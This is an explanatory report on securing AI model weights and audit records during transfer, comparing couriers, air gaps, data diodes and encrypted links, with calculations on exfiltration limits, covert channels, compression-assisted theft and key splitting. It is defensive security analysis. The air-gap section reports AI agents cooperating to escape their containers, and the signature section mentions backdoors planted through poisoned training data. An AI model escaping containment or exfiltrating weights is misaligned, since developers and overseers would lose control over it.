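# Moving AI model weights and audit information by hand-carried or air-gapped channels

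## What is moved, by which routes, and what can go wrong

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), the briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, for a supercomputer not connected to the internet.

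A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Developers also produce audit information: evaluation results, incident reports, logs and other records that outsiders can use to judge a model or its developer. The parties can send both in encrypted form over an ordinary network, or they can use an out-of-band channel, meaning a route separate from the network they normally use, such as a courier, a second network or a separate phone line. In a hand-carried transfer, a person takes the data to its destination on a drive or other medium. The destination is often air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to less trusted systems. Whether such a route is safer than an encrypted link depends on what the parties are moving and on who might want to steal, alter or delay it.

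### Weights, evaluation results and incident reports

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) put frontier models at terabytes of storage and expected them to grow. This size helps the defender, because copying terabytes takes time and someone may notice. Weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive. The same report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, a single digital object that an organisation can lock up, with the research ideas behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can leak through a short conversation.

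Model weights usually change rarely. A developer finishes a version, delivers it and replaces it months later, so a day's delivery time by courier matters little. But joint training across several sites can require frequent transfers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a pilot project in which Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained one model together without pooling their data. At each phase of training, software collected the updated weights from the three sites, averaged them and sent the result back, so using couriers instead would require trips at every phase.

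Evaluation results record what a model could or could not do in testing. A table of scores takes up kilobytes. The full transcripts are larger, but still far smaller than the weights, and they can be hazardous. If a tester asked a model to write a working attack program and it succeeded, the transcript contains the program. Transcripts can also be commercially sensitive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, lists a model's outputs among the assets to guard because a rival could use them to train an imitation or work out how the model was built.

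An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a theft, a break-in or dangerous behaviour by a model. It can need both speed and secrecy, because it loses value by the hour and may describe a weakness that nobody has yet repaired. The first version may only be about a page long, but the parties still have a reason to send it through an out-of-band channel: if intruders are already inside the company's email, they can read an emailed report and learn what the defenders know.

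### Five properties of a good transfer

Secrecy means that only the intended readers can read the data. The usual tool is encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Guarding a key of a few dozen bytes is much easier than guarding terabytes of data, but anyone who gets the key can decrypt the file. Encryption also doesn't hide that a transfer took place or how large it was.

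Integrity means that the data arrived unaltered. To check it, the sender runs the file through a program that computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and the recipient computes the hash again and compares the two. Changing one digit anywhere in the file gives a completely different hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The comparison detects accidental changes, but not an attacker who replaces both the file on a drive and the hash stored next to it. Careful parties therefore send the hash out of band, for instance by reading it over the phone.

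A digital signature does that job more neatly and adds proof of origin. The sender signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key made the signature. The recipient must already have the genuine public key, obtained by a route the attacker did not control. A signature proves only who vouched for the hash, so a developer can still put a valid signature on a false evaluation report.

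Completeness, meaning that everything that should have arrived did arrive, including unfavorable test results, is harder to secure with mathematics. Serial numbers help, and so does a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, because deleting an entry later breaks the sequence. Neither helps if the developer never recorded the entry. For weights, checking completeness mostly means counting files. For audit information, completeness may be the most important property, because the sender is often the party with a motive to leave something out.

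Timeliness means that the data is fresh and arrives while it is still useful. An attacker or a careless clerk can deliver last year's genuine signed report as this month's, unless the signed text includes a date or number that the recipient checks.

### An encrypted network link

On an encrypted link, the two computers first prove their identities to each other, using keys or certificates the parties set up earlier, and agree on a fresh encryption key. The sending computer splits the file into packets, encrypts them, and sends them over the internet or a leased line. The receiving computer decrypts them and writes the file to its disk. Someone who taps the cable can store the packets, count them, or cut the line, but can read them only if the encryption or the software that performs it has a flaw.

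The data is in clear text, its readable form, at both ends, where administrators can reach it, as can an intruder who has taken over either machine. There may be more ends than the network diagram shows: according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers. The parties can reduce the exposure by encrypting the file before it enters the link and keeping the key off the sending machines. The weights must still be decrypted to run the model. Thiergart and colleagues want this to happen only inside the AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does the computing, though they concede that the chips now on sale do not fully meet their requirements.

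Unlike a carried drive, a network link is always there and runs in both directions. An attacker who can break into the machine through the link does not need to break the encryption. The encryption software is also exposed to the outside. According to RAND, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading implementation of the protocol that secures most internet traffic. High-security organisations therefore often put dedicated encryption devices in front of their computers, sometimes two in a row from different makers, so that one maker's mistake does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that is enough over long distances against a leading state.

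### A one-way link or an inspecting gateway

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In the common design, a light source on the sending side shines through an optical fibre to a detector at the far end. The receiving side has no light source, so it cannot send a signal back, whatever software an attacker installs there.

Ordinary file transfer depends on replies from the receiver, however, so the diode needs a helper computer on each side. The first accepts the file, sends the replies that the sender's software requires, and streams the data across to the second, which reassembles it. The receiver cannot request a missing packet, so operators send the data more than once or add redundancy. The sender cannot tell whether the file arrived unless somebody confirms it by another route. Administrators of either helper computer can access any file that passes through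 it, and can read the file unless the sender encrypted it first.

A diode pointing into a protected network lets new weights and software updates in and lets nothing out. A diode pointing out lets logs leave and keeps commands from coming in, but an intruder or insider on the protected side could send stolen weights out along with the logs. One defense is an outbound bandwidth limit, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave. The SL5 draft places this cap at the edge of each weight enclave, an isolated subnetwork in one facility that holds the protected weights and the systems that must read them. In that design, any transfer too large for the cap has to leave by courier on encrypted physical media.

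A cross-domain solution is an approved device that inspects data as it passes between networks of different sensitivity. It may check that a file has the format it claims, strip out hidden content, or hold the file until a human reviewer releases it. These checks require unencrypted data, so the people who run the device, any reviewer and anyone else who controls the device could read or alter it. Operators must therefore choose between inspecting a file and keeping it encrypted from end to end. Inspection makes sense for an incident report, but it is less clear what a filter would look for in a weights file containing many billions of numbers.

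### A hand-carried encrypted drive

A careful hand-carried transfer goes roughly as follows.

1. Staff at the source encrypt the file, hash it, sign the hash and copy everything to a new drive.
2. They record the drive's serial number, put the drive in a locked container, and close it with a tamper-evident seal, which is meant to show that someone opened the container and does little to stop them.
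3. A courier signs for the container and carries it. A custodian answers for it, or for its keys, at any given time. Courier and custodian may be the same person.
4. The source sends the decryption key separately, by a route the courier has no access to.
5. Staff at the destination compare the seal and serial number with the records and plug the drive into an isolated computer kept for the purpose. There they scan it for malicious software and check the signature.
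6. They decrypt the file inside the protected system, then wipe or destroy the drive.

The chain of custody is the written record of who held the item and when, including each handover. US government practice treats this record as part of the protection. Open Security Architecture's *MP-05 Media Transport* reproduces the relevant control from the catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, which requires organisations to protect media outside controlled areas, keep track of them, document the transport and restrict it to authorised people, who may come from outside the organisation. An optional addition calls for an identified custodian. The records help prevent and detect loss or tampering, and detection is often the more realistic aim because a drive spends hours in places that neither party controls.

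If the parties follow these steps, the data is unencrypted only on the source and destination computers. A thief who takes the drive can't read the model unless the key is in the same briefcase. The person who made the copy, the courier, the recipient, and possibly hotel or border staff can all physically touch the drive, so many organisations apply a two-person rule, under which nobody handles it alone.

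The drive also creates two risks that have little to do with the journey. First, it is an additional copy of the weights, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies as an attack route. Second, someone plugs it into a system whose owners worked hard to keep outside devices out. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Encryption does not prevent this, because the hardware can attack the computer before anyone opens the file.

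### Bringing the reader to the data

The remaining option is to leave the data where it is. The host keeps the weights or records on a computer in a guarded room. The auditor hands over phones and other devices and works there at the host's terminal. A guard or colleague may stay throughout, and the host may review the auditor's notes before the notes leave the building.

Unencrypted information appears on the host's computer, on the screen and in the auditor's memory, which cannot be wiped. The arrangement protects weights well but ideas poorly, because a visitor cannot memorise terabytes of data but can remember a method or a damaging test result. Taking away that kind of knowledge may be the main purpose of an audit.

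Auditors must also trust the host more when they work in the host's room. With a delivered and signed file, they can run their own checks on their own machines. In the host's room, they see only what the host's computer displays, and must trust that the model is the one the host sells, or that the log is complete. Arms inspectors have faced a sharper form of this problem with nuclear warheads, whose design the owner cannot reveal. They used an information barrier, which is equipment that measures the secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed yes-or-no result, though both sides must then trust the equipment.

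### No connection, or a connection that software has switched off

People use the word "isolated" for two different arrangements. In one, no cable or radio links the protected computer to anything less trusted. In the other, the link exists, but a setting, a firewall or a software container (a walled-off environment inside a computer that may also run other things) keeps programs from using it. The second arrangement is cheap and convenient, but it fails if someone misconfigures the setting or a program finds a flaw in the barrier. That program could be an AI agent rather than a human attacker's tool. Croxton (2026), in *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, reported that hundreds of AI agents had worked together to escape their containers. In the first arrangement, a software flaw can't give a program access to an outside network because the computer has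 no physical connection to one.

RAND puts the boundary in the same place. From the fourth of its five security levels upward, it says defenders should build the restriction into hardware and no longer rely on software assurances at the critical points.

An air gap separates a trusted network from everything outside it, but the trusted network may be large. Vox describes the Los Alamos computers as a closed system, yet scientists at Sandia and Livermore use the same supercomputer, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) calls it a shared resource for the country's nuclear security laboratories. The network in the SL5 draft is also "air-gapped" but spans several sites over encrypted links. Los Alamos isolates some nuclear data more strictly, on magnetic tapes, because officials consider it too sensitive for an accessible network.

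An air gap leaves some paths open. People carry media and equipment across it, and computers emit signals that their designers never intended as communication, such as radio waves, sound and light. An attacker who has planted software on an isolated computer can modulate these signals to send data out, which makes them a covert channel.

An air gap does not suit a model that serves the public, because the model must answer requests over the internet. RAND's strictest security level calls for storage on a completely isolated network but makes an exception for production use.

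### How strong an attacker

Whether a channel is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions. The figures in these definitions are upper bounds for a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
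| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hacker choosing easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with few resources and real access | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee |
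| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | State resources, including legal cover and interception of communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one of these classes and includes the measures of the levels below it. For example, an SL3 system can likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders. RAND words its definition of SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations.

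The scale suggests that switching routes changes the kind of attack more than it changes the attacker. An OC4 agency can intercept communications, which is a reason to keep the data off networks. But the same agency employs people who recruit informants and break into buildings, and a courier is an obvious target for them. The route matters even less against insiders. A senior researcher with legitimate access sees the unencrypted data before the transfer starts, and the two-person rule and limits on copying are what restrain them, however the data then travels.

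### Where the evidence comes from

The case for or against a hand-carried channel rests on several kinds of evidence, which vary widely in quality. We can calculate how long a terabyte takes to move and how much time encryption adds. Experts have judged which attacks are feasible, and committees have written those judgements into design standards. Researchers have extracted data from isolated computers and tested seals in the laboratory. Investigators have documented break-ins to isolated networks, and organisations have had to admit to lost drives and careless couriers. The evidence also includes a few AI deployments, some experience of reporting evaluations and incidents, and a longer history of arms control trials.

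Little of the public record concerns AI models directly. Weights valuable enough for an intelligence agency to want are recent, few deliveries to isolated networks have become public, and the people involved have good reasons not to describe their procedures. So most of the record comes from nuclear plants, armies and ordinary offices, and how well it applies to AI models depends on the case. Drives get lost regardless of what they hold, but a covert channel that leaks a password in seconds may be too slow to leak terabytes of weights. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A tally of known break-ins will therefore understate what the strongest attackers can do, and the absence of any published theft of weights from a courier or an air-gapped network is weak evidence that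 none has happened.

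## What calculation shows: file size, transfer time and encryption

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the channel. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or 2 terabytes (TB).

### Moving two terabytes

A link that carries 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) moves the weights in about 27 minutes. The transfer takes 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s and nearly two days at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). A courier who needs six hours from door to door averages about 740 Mbit/s, so driving is faster than using any link below that rate.

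The six hours do not include copying. With a solid-state drive that reads and writes one gigabyte per second, copying takes 33 minutes at each end and the average transfer rate falls to 625 Mbit/s. With an ordinary external hard disk at 150 megabytes per second, copying takes longer than the trip across town, and the average is about 330 Mbit/s. Encryption adds little time, because a processor that encrypts two gigabytes per second finishes the file in 17 minutes and can do so during copying. The encrypted file is almost the same size as the original.

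A courier with ten drives delivers 20 TB in the same six hours, but a one-page incident report also takes six hours. Extra drives raise capacity but don't shorten the delay, which matters when sites train a model jointly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates once a day on physical media. If each update is as large as the weights, one delivery a day averages only 185 Mbit/s, which a courier can manage. However, 300 rounds of exchange then take 300 days, while sending the same data over the 10 Gbit/s link takes under six days.

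### Slowing a thief down

A defender can use the same calculation to choose an outbound bandwidth limit. At about 0.5 Mbit/s, stealing 2 TB over the network would take a year. The SL5 draft doesn't specify a limit, but it assumes that the weights are far larger than the outputs that need to leave.

Whether that assumption holds depends on what the model is used for. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a user of a text-only service receives about 240,000 bits a day, roughly ten pages. A limit of 0.5 Mbit/s is then enough for 180,000 users. If each user also gets one image a day, the limit supports about 3,500 users, and if they get half an hour each of generated speech and video, it supports fewer than five. The paper assumes a public service with 100 million daily users, whose text alone comes to 2.4 × 10¹³ bits a day, 1.5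 times the size of the weights. Compressing the text would help, but no single limit can allow that much output each day and still prevent the weights from being copied out within a year. The 0.5 Mbit/s limit suits a research system with a modest number of internal users.

Thieves can also compress the weights. Tenfold compression would cut a year-long transfer to about five weeks. Brown and colleagues claim factors of 16 to 100 for a thief willing to use computing power to repair the model afterwards. The transfer would then take about 23 days at a factor of 16 and less than four days at a factor of 100.

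The upper end of that range is somewhat doubtful. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a cut from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, about fourteenfold, lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 56.5 to 54.9. A model with 7 billion parameters lost more from its starting score of 70.5, dropping 5 points after a fivefold cut and 9 after a sevenfold cut, though the researchers also gave it much less repair training. The most extreme factor, 160, comes from a 70-billion-parameter model. For that model, the researchers measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, without fully testing whether the model still worked. They found signs that larger models compress more easily. Tenfold compression of a trillion-parameter model is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, but the study did not test it.

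Delay helps only if somebody notices the theft. Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of success at (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day and *T* is the number of days. If *p* is 0.1%, as they assume, a theft lasting a year succeeds 69% of the time, so the limit achieves little. If *p* is 1%, the success rate drops to under 3%, but tenfold compression shortens the theft and brings the rate back to 69%. A defender could make the theft take a year again by lowering the limit tenfold, to 50 kilobits per second, but this would leave a tenth as much room for legitimate output. The formula is crude, as the paper concedes, because a real thief who sends more data per day probably also attracts more attention.

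### Small secrets leak faster than large ones

An isolated computer has no outbound link whose bandwidth could be limited, but it may have covert channels. Researchers have reported rates on the order of 1,000 bits per second for some of these. At that speed, whether a secret can be leaked in a practical amount of time depends almost entirely on its size.

| What leaks | Size | At 0.5 Mbit/s | At 1,000 bits per second |
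|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | 1 year | 500 years |
| Weights, compressed tenfold | 200 GB | 5 weeks | 50 years |
| Full evaluation transcripts | 1 GB | 4.4 hours | 3 months |
| Incident report | 100 kB | 1.6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | under a millisecond | a quarter of a second |

Isolation therefore protects weights extremely well against slow leaks, but it hardly protects a short report from them. An organisation that keeps its incident reports on the same isolated network as its weights shouldn't expect both to be equally secure.

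The last row also matters for the weights. Encryption makes them safe to carry, but a thief who has copied the encrypted drive, perhaps in the courier's hotel, needs only the 256-bit key to read them. A channel out of the isolated building that would take 500 years to leak the 2 TB of weights can leak the key in a quarter of a second.

One way to protect the key is to keep it where intruders' software cannot read it. The SL5 draft calls for AI accelerators to store keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer cannot access. Another way is to make the key enormous, which assumes that an intruder cannot move a large amount of data out without detection. *Format Preserving Encryption in the Bounded Retrieval Model* (2023) describes such a scheme by Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, in which the computer reads bits at random positions in the giant key and derives an ordinary short key from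 them. At 1,000 bits per second, a 1 TB key would take about 250 years to leak.

This helps less than it seems to for a drive full of weights. The security guarantee assumes that the leak happened before the encryption. An intruder who is still present when the machine decrypts the file can leak the short derived key. Both parties also need a terabyte of key material beforehand, presumably delivered by courier.

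### What the carrier of an encrypted drive can still do

If the key is random and the software has no flaws, the courier can't read the encrypted file. A thief who tests 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to find a 256-bit key. But a password of eight random keyboard characters has only about 6 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations, and a thief who can test a trillion per second would try them all in less than two hours. The thief can run this search on their own equipment, where nothing limits failed attempts. So whoever prepares the drive should use a full-length random key, even though no one can memorise it.

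The courier also can't change the contents undetected, because the signature check would fail. The courier can still lose, destroy or delay the drive, or swap it for last month's, and also learns who is sending something to whom.

Copying the drive is less likely to be noticed than stealing it. At one gigabyte per second, it takes 33 minutes alone with the drive. Sending the encryption key separately makes it less likely that an adversary can read the copy. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of getting access to any one carrier. If the drive and key travel together, the adversary has a 5% chance of reading the weights. That chance falls to 0.25% if they travel with two carriers whose risks are independent.

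The sender can improve on this at no cost by holding back the key until the recipient confirms by phone that the drive has arrived with its seal intact and that the encrypted file has a valid signature. If the drive disappears on the way, the sender destroys the key, leaving the thief with 2 TB of data they can't decrypt. This doesn't protect against a thief who copies the drive and puts it back.

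With public-key encryption, no secret key needs to travel. The sender encrypts the file key with the recipient's public key, and only the matching private key, which never leaves the recipient's building, can recover it. As with signatures, the public key must be genuine. The method is convenient, but the main reason to hesitate is that someone who keeps a copy of the encrypted file may be able to decrypt it in ten years.

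### Recorded today, read later

Someone who copies an encrypted file can store it and wait for the key to leak, perhaps through an old backup or a disgruntled employee who sells it. A network can be safer than a drive in this respect. On a well-configured link, the two computers erase each session's key when the session ends, so there is no key left to steal later. The key to a drive must be kept at least until the drive arrives, and in practice it may stay in a safe for years.

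A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would reverse the comparison. The computers on a network link usually agree on their session key by public-key methods, and an eavesdropper can record that exchange along with the data. A quantum computer could later work out the key from the recording. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* notes that no quantum computer capable of this is known to exist, but that upgrading encryption later does not protect data already captured.

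It is uncertain when quantum computers will be able to break current public-key encryption, but estimates of the hardware needed have fallen. The Quantum Insider's *Why 2026 Matters for Quantum Security* puts the 2019 estimate at about 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and the 2025 estimate at under one million. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to replace the vulnerable methods. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), sensitive US federal systems must adopt quantum-resistant ways of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030, and NIST will disallow the old public-key methods under its standards after 2035. The federal deadlines don't bind every business. Past transitions of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

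Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key cryptography. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's view that its approved symmetric methods, in which both sides hold the same secret key, should remain adequate if they offer at least 128 bits of security today. Hand-carrying therefore has a cryptographic advantage when the drive is encrypted with a 256-bit symmetric key and a second courier delivers that key by hand, because no public-key exchange is needed. The advantage disappears if the sender, for convenience, encrypts the symmetric key with an ordinary public key, and it shrinks as network links adopt the quantum-resistant methods that NIST standardised in August 2024.

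How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret, and the small audit files may need longer protection than the weights. If rivals overtake a model within two years, a thief who can read its weights in 2036 gains little. But an evaluation transcript that contains a usable weapon design will be just as dangerous then, and an incident report may name an informant who is still alive.

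### What a signature on a model proves

A large model consists of many files, including some that tell the software how to load the weights and how to split text into units. To sign the model, the developer lists every file's hash in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient refuses to load the model if any hash differs or a file is missing. Hashing 2 TB at two gigabytes per second adds only 17 minutes to a six-hour trip. It makes sense to repeat the check each time the system loads the model, because somebody may alter the files after delivery.

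The SL5 draft similarly requires accelerators to check the signature on all code before running it, but that particular control doesn't cover the weights. An attacker who changes the weights can change what a model does without altering any signed code, so model signing protects against an attack that code signing misses.

A signature on a model or report shows only that someone with the private key signed it, and that person may have stolen the key. It does not show that the model is safe to use. The developer may have unknowingly signed a model in which poisoned training data had planted a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

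The recipient of an audit needs to know whether the model on the drive is the one in the evaluation report. The evaluator can hash the weights they tested and put the hash in the signed report, for the recipient to compare with the hash of the weights on the drive. But an evaluator who tested the model through the developer's online service never had the weights, and can only repeat the hash the developer supplied. Developers also often convert weights from 16 bits to 8 so that the model costs less to run. The conversion changes every hash, so the weights no longer match the report, even though the model's behaviour may barely change. Somebody then has to sign the converted version as well and vouch that the old test results still apply to it.

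Quantum computers threaten signatures too. ITPro's *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* describes a G7 advisory warning that attackers could impersonate trusted parties and forge trusted data. Forged signatures are less of a problem for past deliveries than broken encryption is. A forger in 2036 can't alter a drive that the recipient checked in 2026, but might fabricate an evaluation report with a 2026 date and a signature that looks genuine. Anyone who archives audit records for the long term should therefore add a quantum-resistant signature before such forgery becomes possible.

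### Splitting a key among couriers

Secret sharing divides a key into pieces, called shares, so that a chosen number of them restores the key and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

In the simplest version, the recipient needs all three shares. The sender generates two random strings, *A* and *B*, each as long as the key *K*, and computes *C* = *K* ⊕ *A* ⊕ *B*. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Three couriers carry *A*, *B* and *C* separately. The recipient recovers *K* by computing *A* ⊕ *B* ⊕ *C*, while any two of the strings look like random noise.

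To make any two of three shares enough to recover the key, the sender picks a random straight line whose height at zero is the key and gives each courier a different point on it. Any two couriers can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one courier learns nothing about the key because lines through a single point can have any height at zero. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, which keeps every possible key equally likely. Each share is as large as the secret, so it makes sense to split the 32-byte key and leave the 2 TB file in one piece.

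The odds in this example are invented. An adversary has a 5% chance of bribing any given courier, each courier has a 1% chance of losing the share, and what happens to one courier is independent of what happens to the others.

| Arrangement | Adversary gets the key | Recipient doesn't get the key |
|---|---|---|
| One courier carries the whole key | 5% | 1% |
| Three shares, all three needed | 0.0125% | 3.0% |
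| Three shares, any two needed | 0.73% | 0.03% |

When the recipient needs all three shares, the adversary must bribe all three couriers, which has a chance of 0.05³. Losing any one share ruins the delivery, which has a chance of 1 − 0.99³. When two shares are enough, the adversary succeeds by bribing two or three couriers, which has a chance of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³. The delivery then fails only if two or three shares are lost, which has a chance of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³.

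Requiring any two of three shares to rebuild a key makes both loss and theft of the key less likely than sending it with a single courier. Requiring all three may still be better, because theft is worse than loss. If a share goes missing, the sender can make a new set and try again the next day, but nobody can take a key back from an adversary.

The table understates the risk in one way, because it assumes that a bribed courier reads the share and still delivers it. If bribed couriers throw their shares away instead, the chance of a failed delivery rises to 17% when all three shares are needed and to 1% when two are enough. A bribed courier can also deliver an altered share, and the basic schemes then produce a wrong key without warning. Schemes that cope with altered shares are called robust, and they are harder to design than they look. Bellare and Rogaway (2007), in *Robust Computational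 Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, showed that a robust protocol from 1993 can be insecure with some encryption methods.

*Revisiting Shared Data Protection Against Key Exposure* (Kapusta, Rambaud and Memmi, 2019) presents schemes that limit the damage if an adversary gets the key. They spread the encrypted data over several storage locations, so the adversary still needs the data from all of them. Parties could split a file across drives and couriers in the same way, but losing one drive would then mean losing the file.

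The table's weakest assumption is that the risks to each courier are independent. Suppose all three couriers come from one agency, and there is a 1% chance that the adversary controls the person who vets them, and through that person all three couriers. The risk in the three-share arrangement then rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, and it stays near 1% however many couriers the agency adds. Losses can also be linked, for example if all three couriers take the same flight. The couriers should therefore come from different organisations and travel by different routes, but this is expensive and a small company may be unable to arrange it. Even then, one computer holds the whole key before the split, and another holds it after the recipient combines the shares.

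### What a courier adds once the data is encrypted

Keeping a properly encrypted file off the network is a weak reason to use a courier. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the encryption has a flaw the adversary can exploit, and that the adversary records everything on the network but has only a 5% chance of copying a drive. Using a courier then lowers the risk of the data being exposed in transit from 1% to 0.05%. This reduction is less than one percentage point, and the courier may lose the drive.

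The computers at the two ends matter more than the channel between them. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance per year of getting into the destination computer through its network connection and taking the weights after decryption. With an encrypted link, the total risk is about 11%. If a courier carries the weights but the destination stays connected for email, updates and remote administration, the total is still about 10%. Using a courier substantially reduces the total risk only if the owner can then disconnect the destination from the network.

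Suppose the owner does, and the remaining danger is that a drive brings in malicious software. If that happens on 0.5% of deliveries, the risk over a year is about 2% with four deliveries. It reaches 10% with 21 deliveries and 84% with one every day. Couriers therefore suit an organisation that installs a new model every few months, but not one that moves data in daily, as the SL5 draft's speculative scheme for distributed training would.

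These percentages overstate the danger from the drive in one respect, because malicious software that arrives on a drive has to work without instructions and can only get the weights out on an outgoing drive or through a covert channel that would take centuries. An intruder on a standing two-way link can watch what happens, correct mistakes and download the weights in 27 minutes. Software that arrives on a drive can still sabotage the model or leak a key.

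A data diode that points inward also removes the two-way connection. At 1 Gbit/s it delivers the weights in 4.4 hours, or about nine if the operators send everything twice to be safe. For regular imports where the parties can lay or lease a line, the diode is faster than a courier and nobody has to plug in an unfamiliar drive. A courier is better where no suitable line exists, or where weights have to leave an enclave whose outbound limit would make the transfer take a year.

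## Expert estimates and design standards

Comparing channels by calculation requires the odds that an attacker taps a line, bribes a courier or gets into an isolated network. No measured odds for AI companies are public. The closest substitute is a set of scores that RAND collected from experts for its 2024 report on weight theft. Other specialists have since used similar judgements to write draft standards and designs that specify when weights may cross a cable and when somebody must carry them.

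### How RAND collected its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if several experts testified to secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. The researchers showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops to debate them in person. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough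 averages. The researchers set aside opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done.

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The probability applies to one operation against one arbitrary target. It combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk.

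| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Side channels, including leaked emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

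Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, so the estimate for any one method may rest on a few opinions. Only two of the 32 experts specialized in insider threats, which is few for judging bribes and planted employees, although some of the government experts presumably knew the subject too. People who see a provisional score before giving their own also tend to stay close to it.

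### Replacing a network with people

Every row in the table scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, so the choice of channel hardly matters against them. These attackers have easier ways in. RAND gives them scores of 3 and 4 for tricking employees, and the same for exploiting software the owner hasn't updated.

Taken literally, the table's estimates count against using couriers. Bribery scores at least as high as wiretapping in every column, and two points higher at OC3. A crime syndicate has a 20–40% chance of tapping a line and a 60–80% chance of bribing someone to cooperate, so a company worried mainly about criminals would appear to be less secure if it moved its weights by courier instead of by cable.

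Isolating the destination looks better. Getting into an air-gapped network never scores higher than wiretapping. At OC4, the level of an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence agency, it scores 2 and wiretapping scores 4. At OC5, the scores are 4 and 5. The advantage is therefore largest against agencies that are serious about the target but have not made it a top national priority.

The literal reading overstates the risk of using couriers, because a company that uses a network also employs people an attacker can bribe, including administrators who can reach the unencrypted weights. A courier who holds an encrypted drive and no key is a poor target by comparison, and using couriers adds only one or two people to what may be dozens of potential targets. Carrying a drive adds more to the risk in the fourth row, physical access to devices in other locations, because the drive leaves the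 guarded building. The estimate in that row rises from 3 at OC3 to 5 at OC5. The main defences against this risk are encrypting the drive and delivering the key separately.

RAND's assumptions about the victim also make the rows hard to compare. The victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, roughly SL1, but RAND assumes it has a particular defence if the attack method exists to defeat that defence. The first row therefore describes attacks on a company that has an air gap, while the bribery row describes attacks on a company with ordinary hiring practices. An organisation that vets its couriers and sends them in pairs should do better than the bribery score suggests, but the table does not show how much better.

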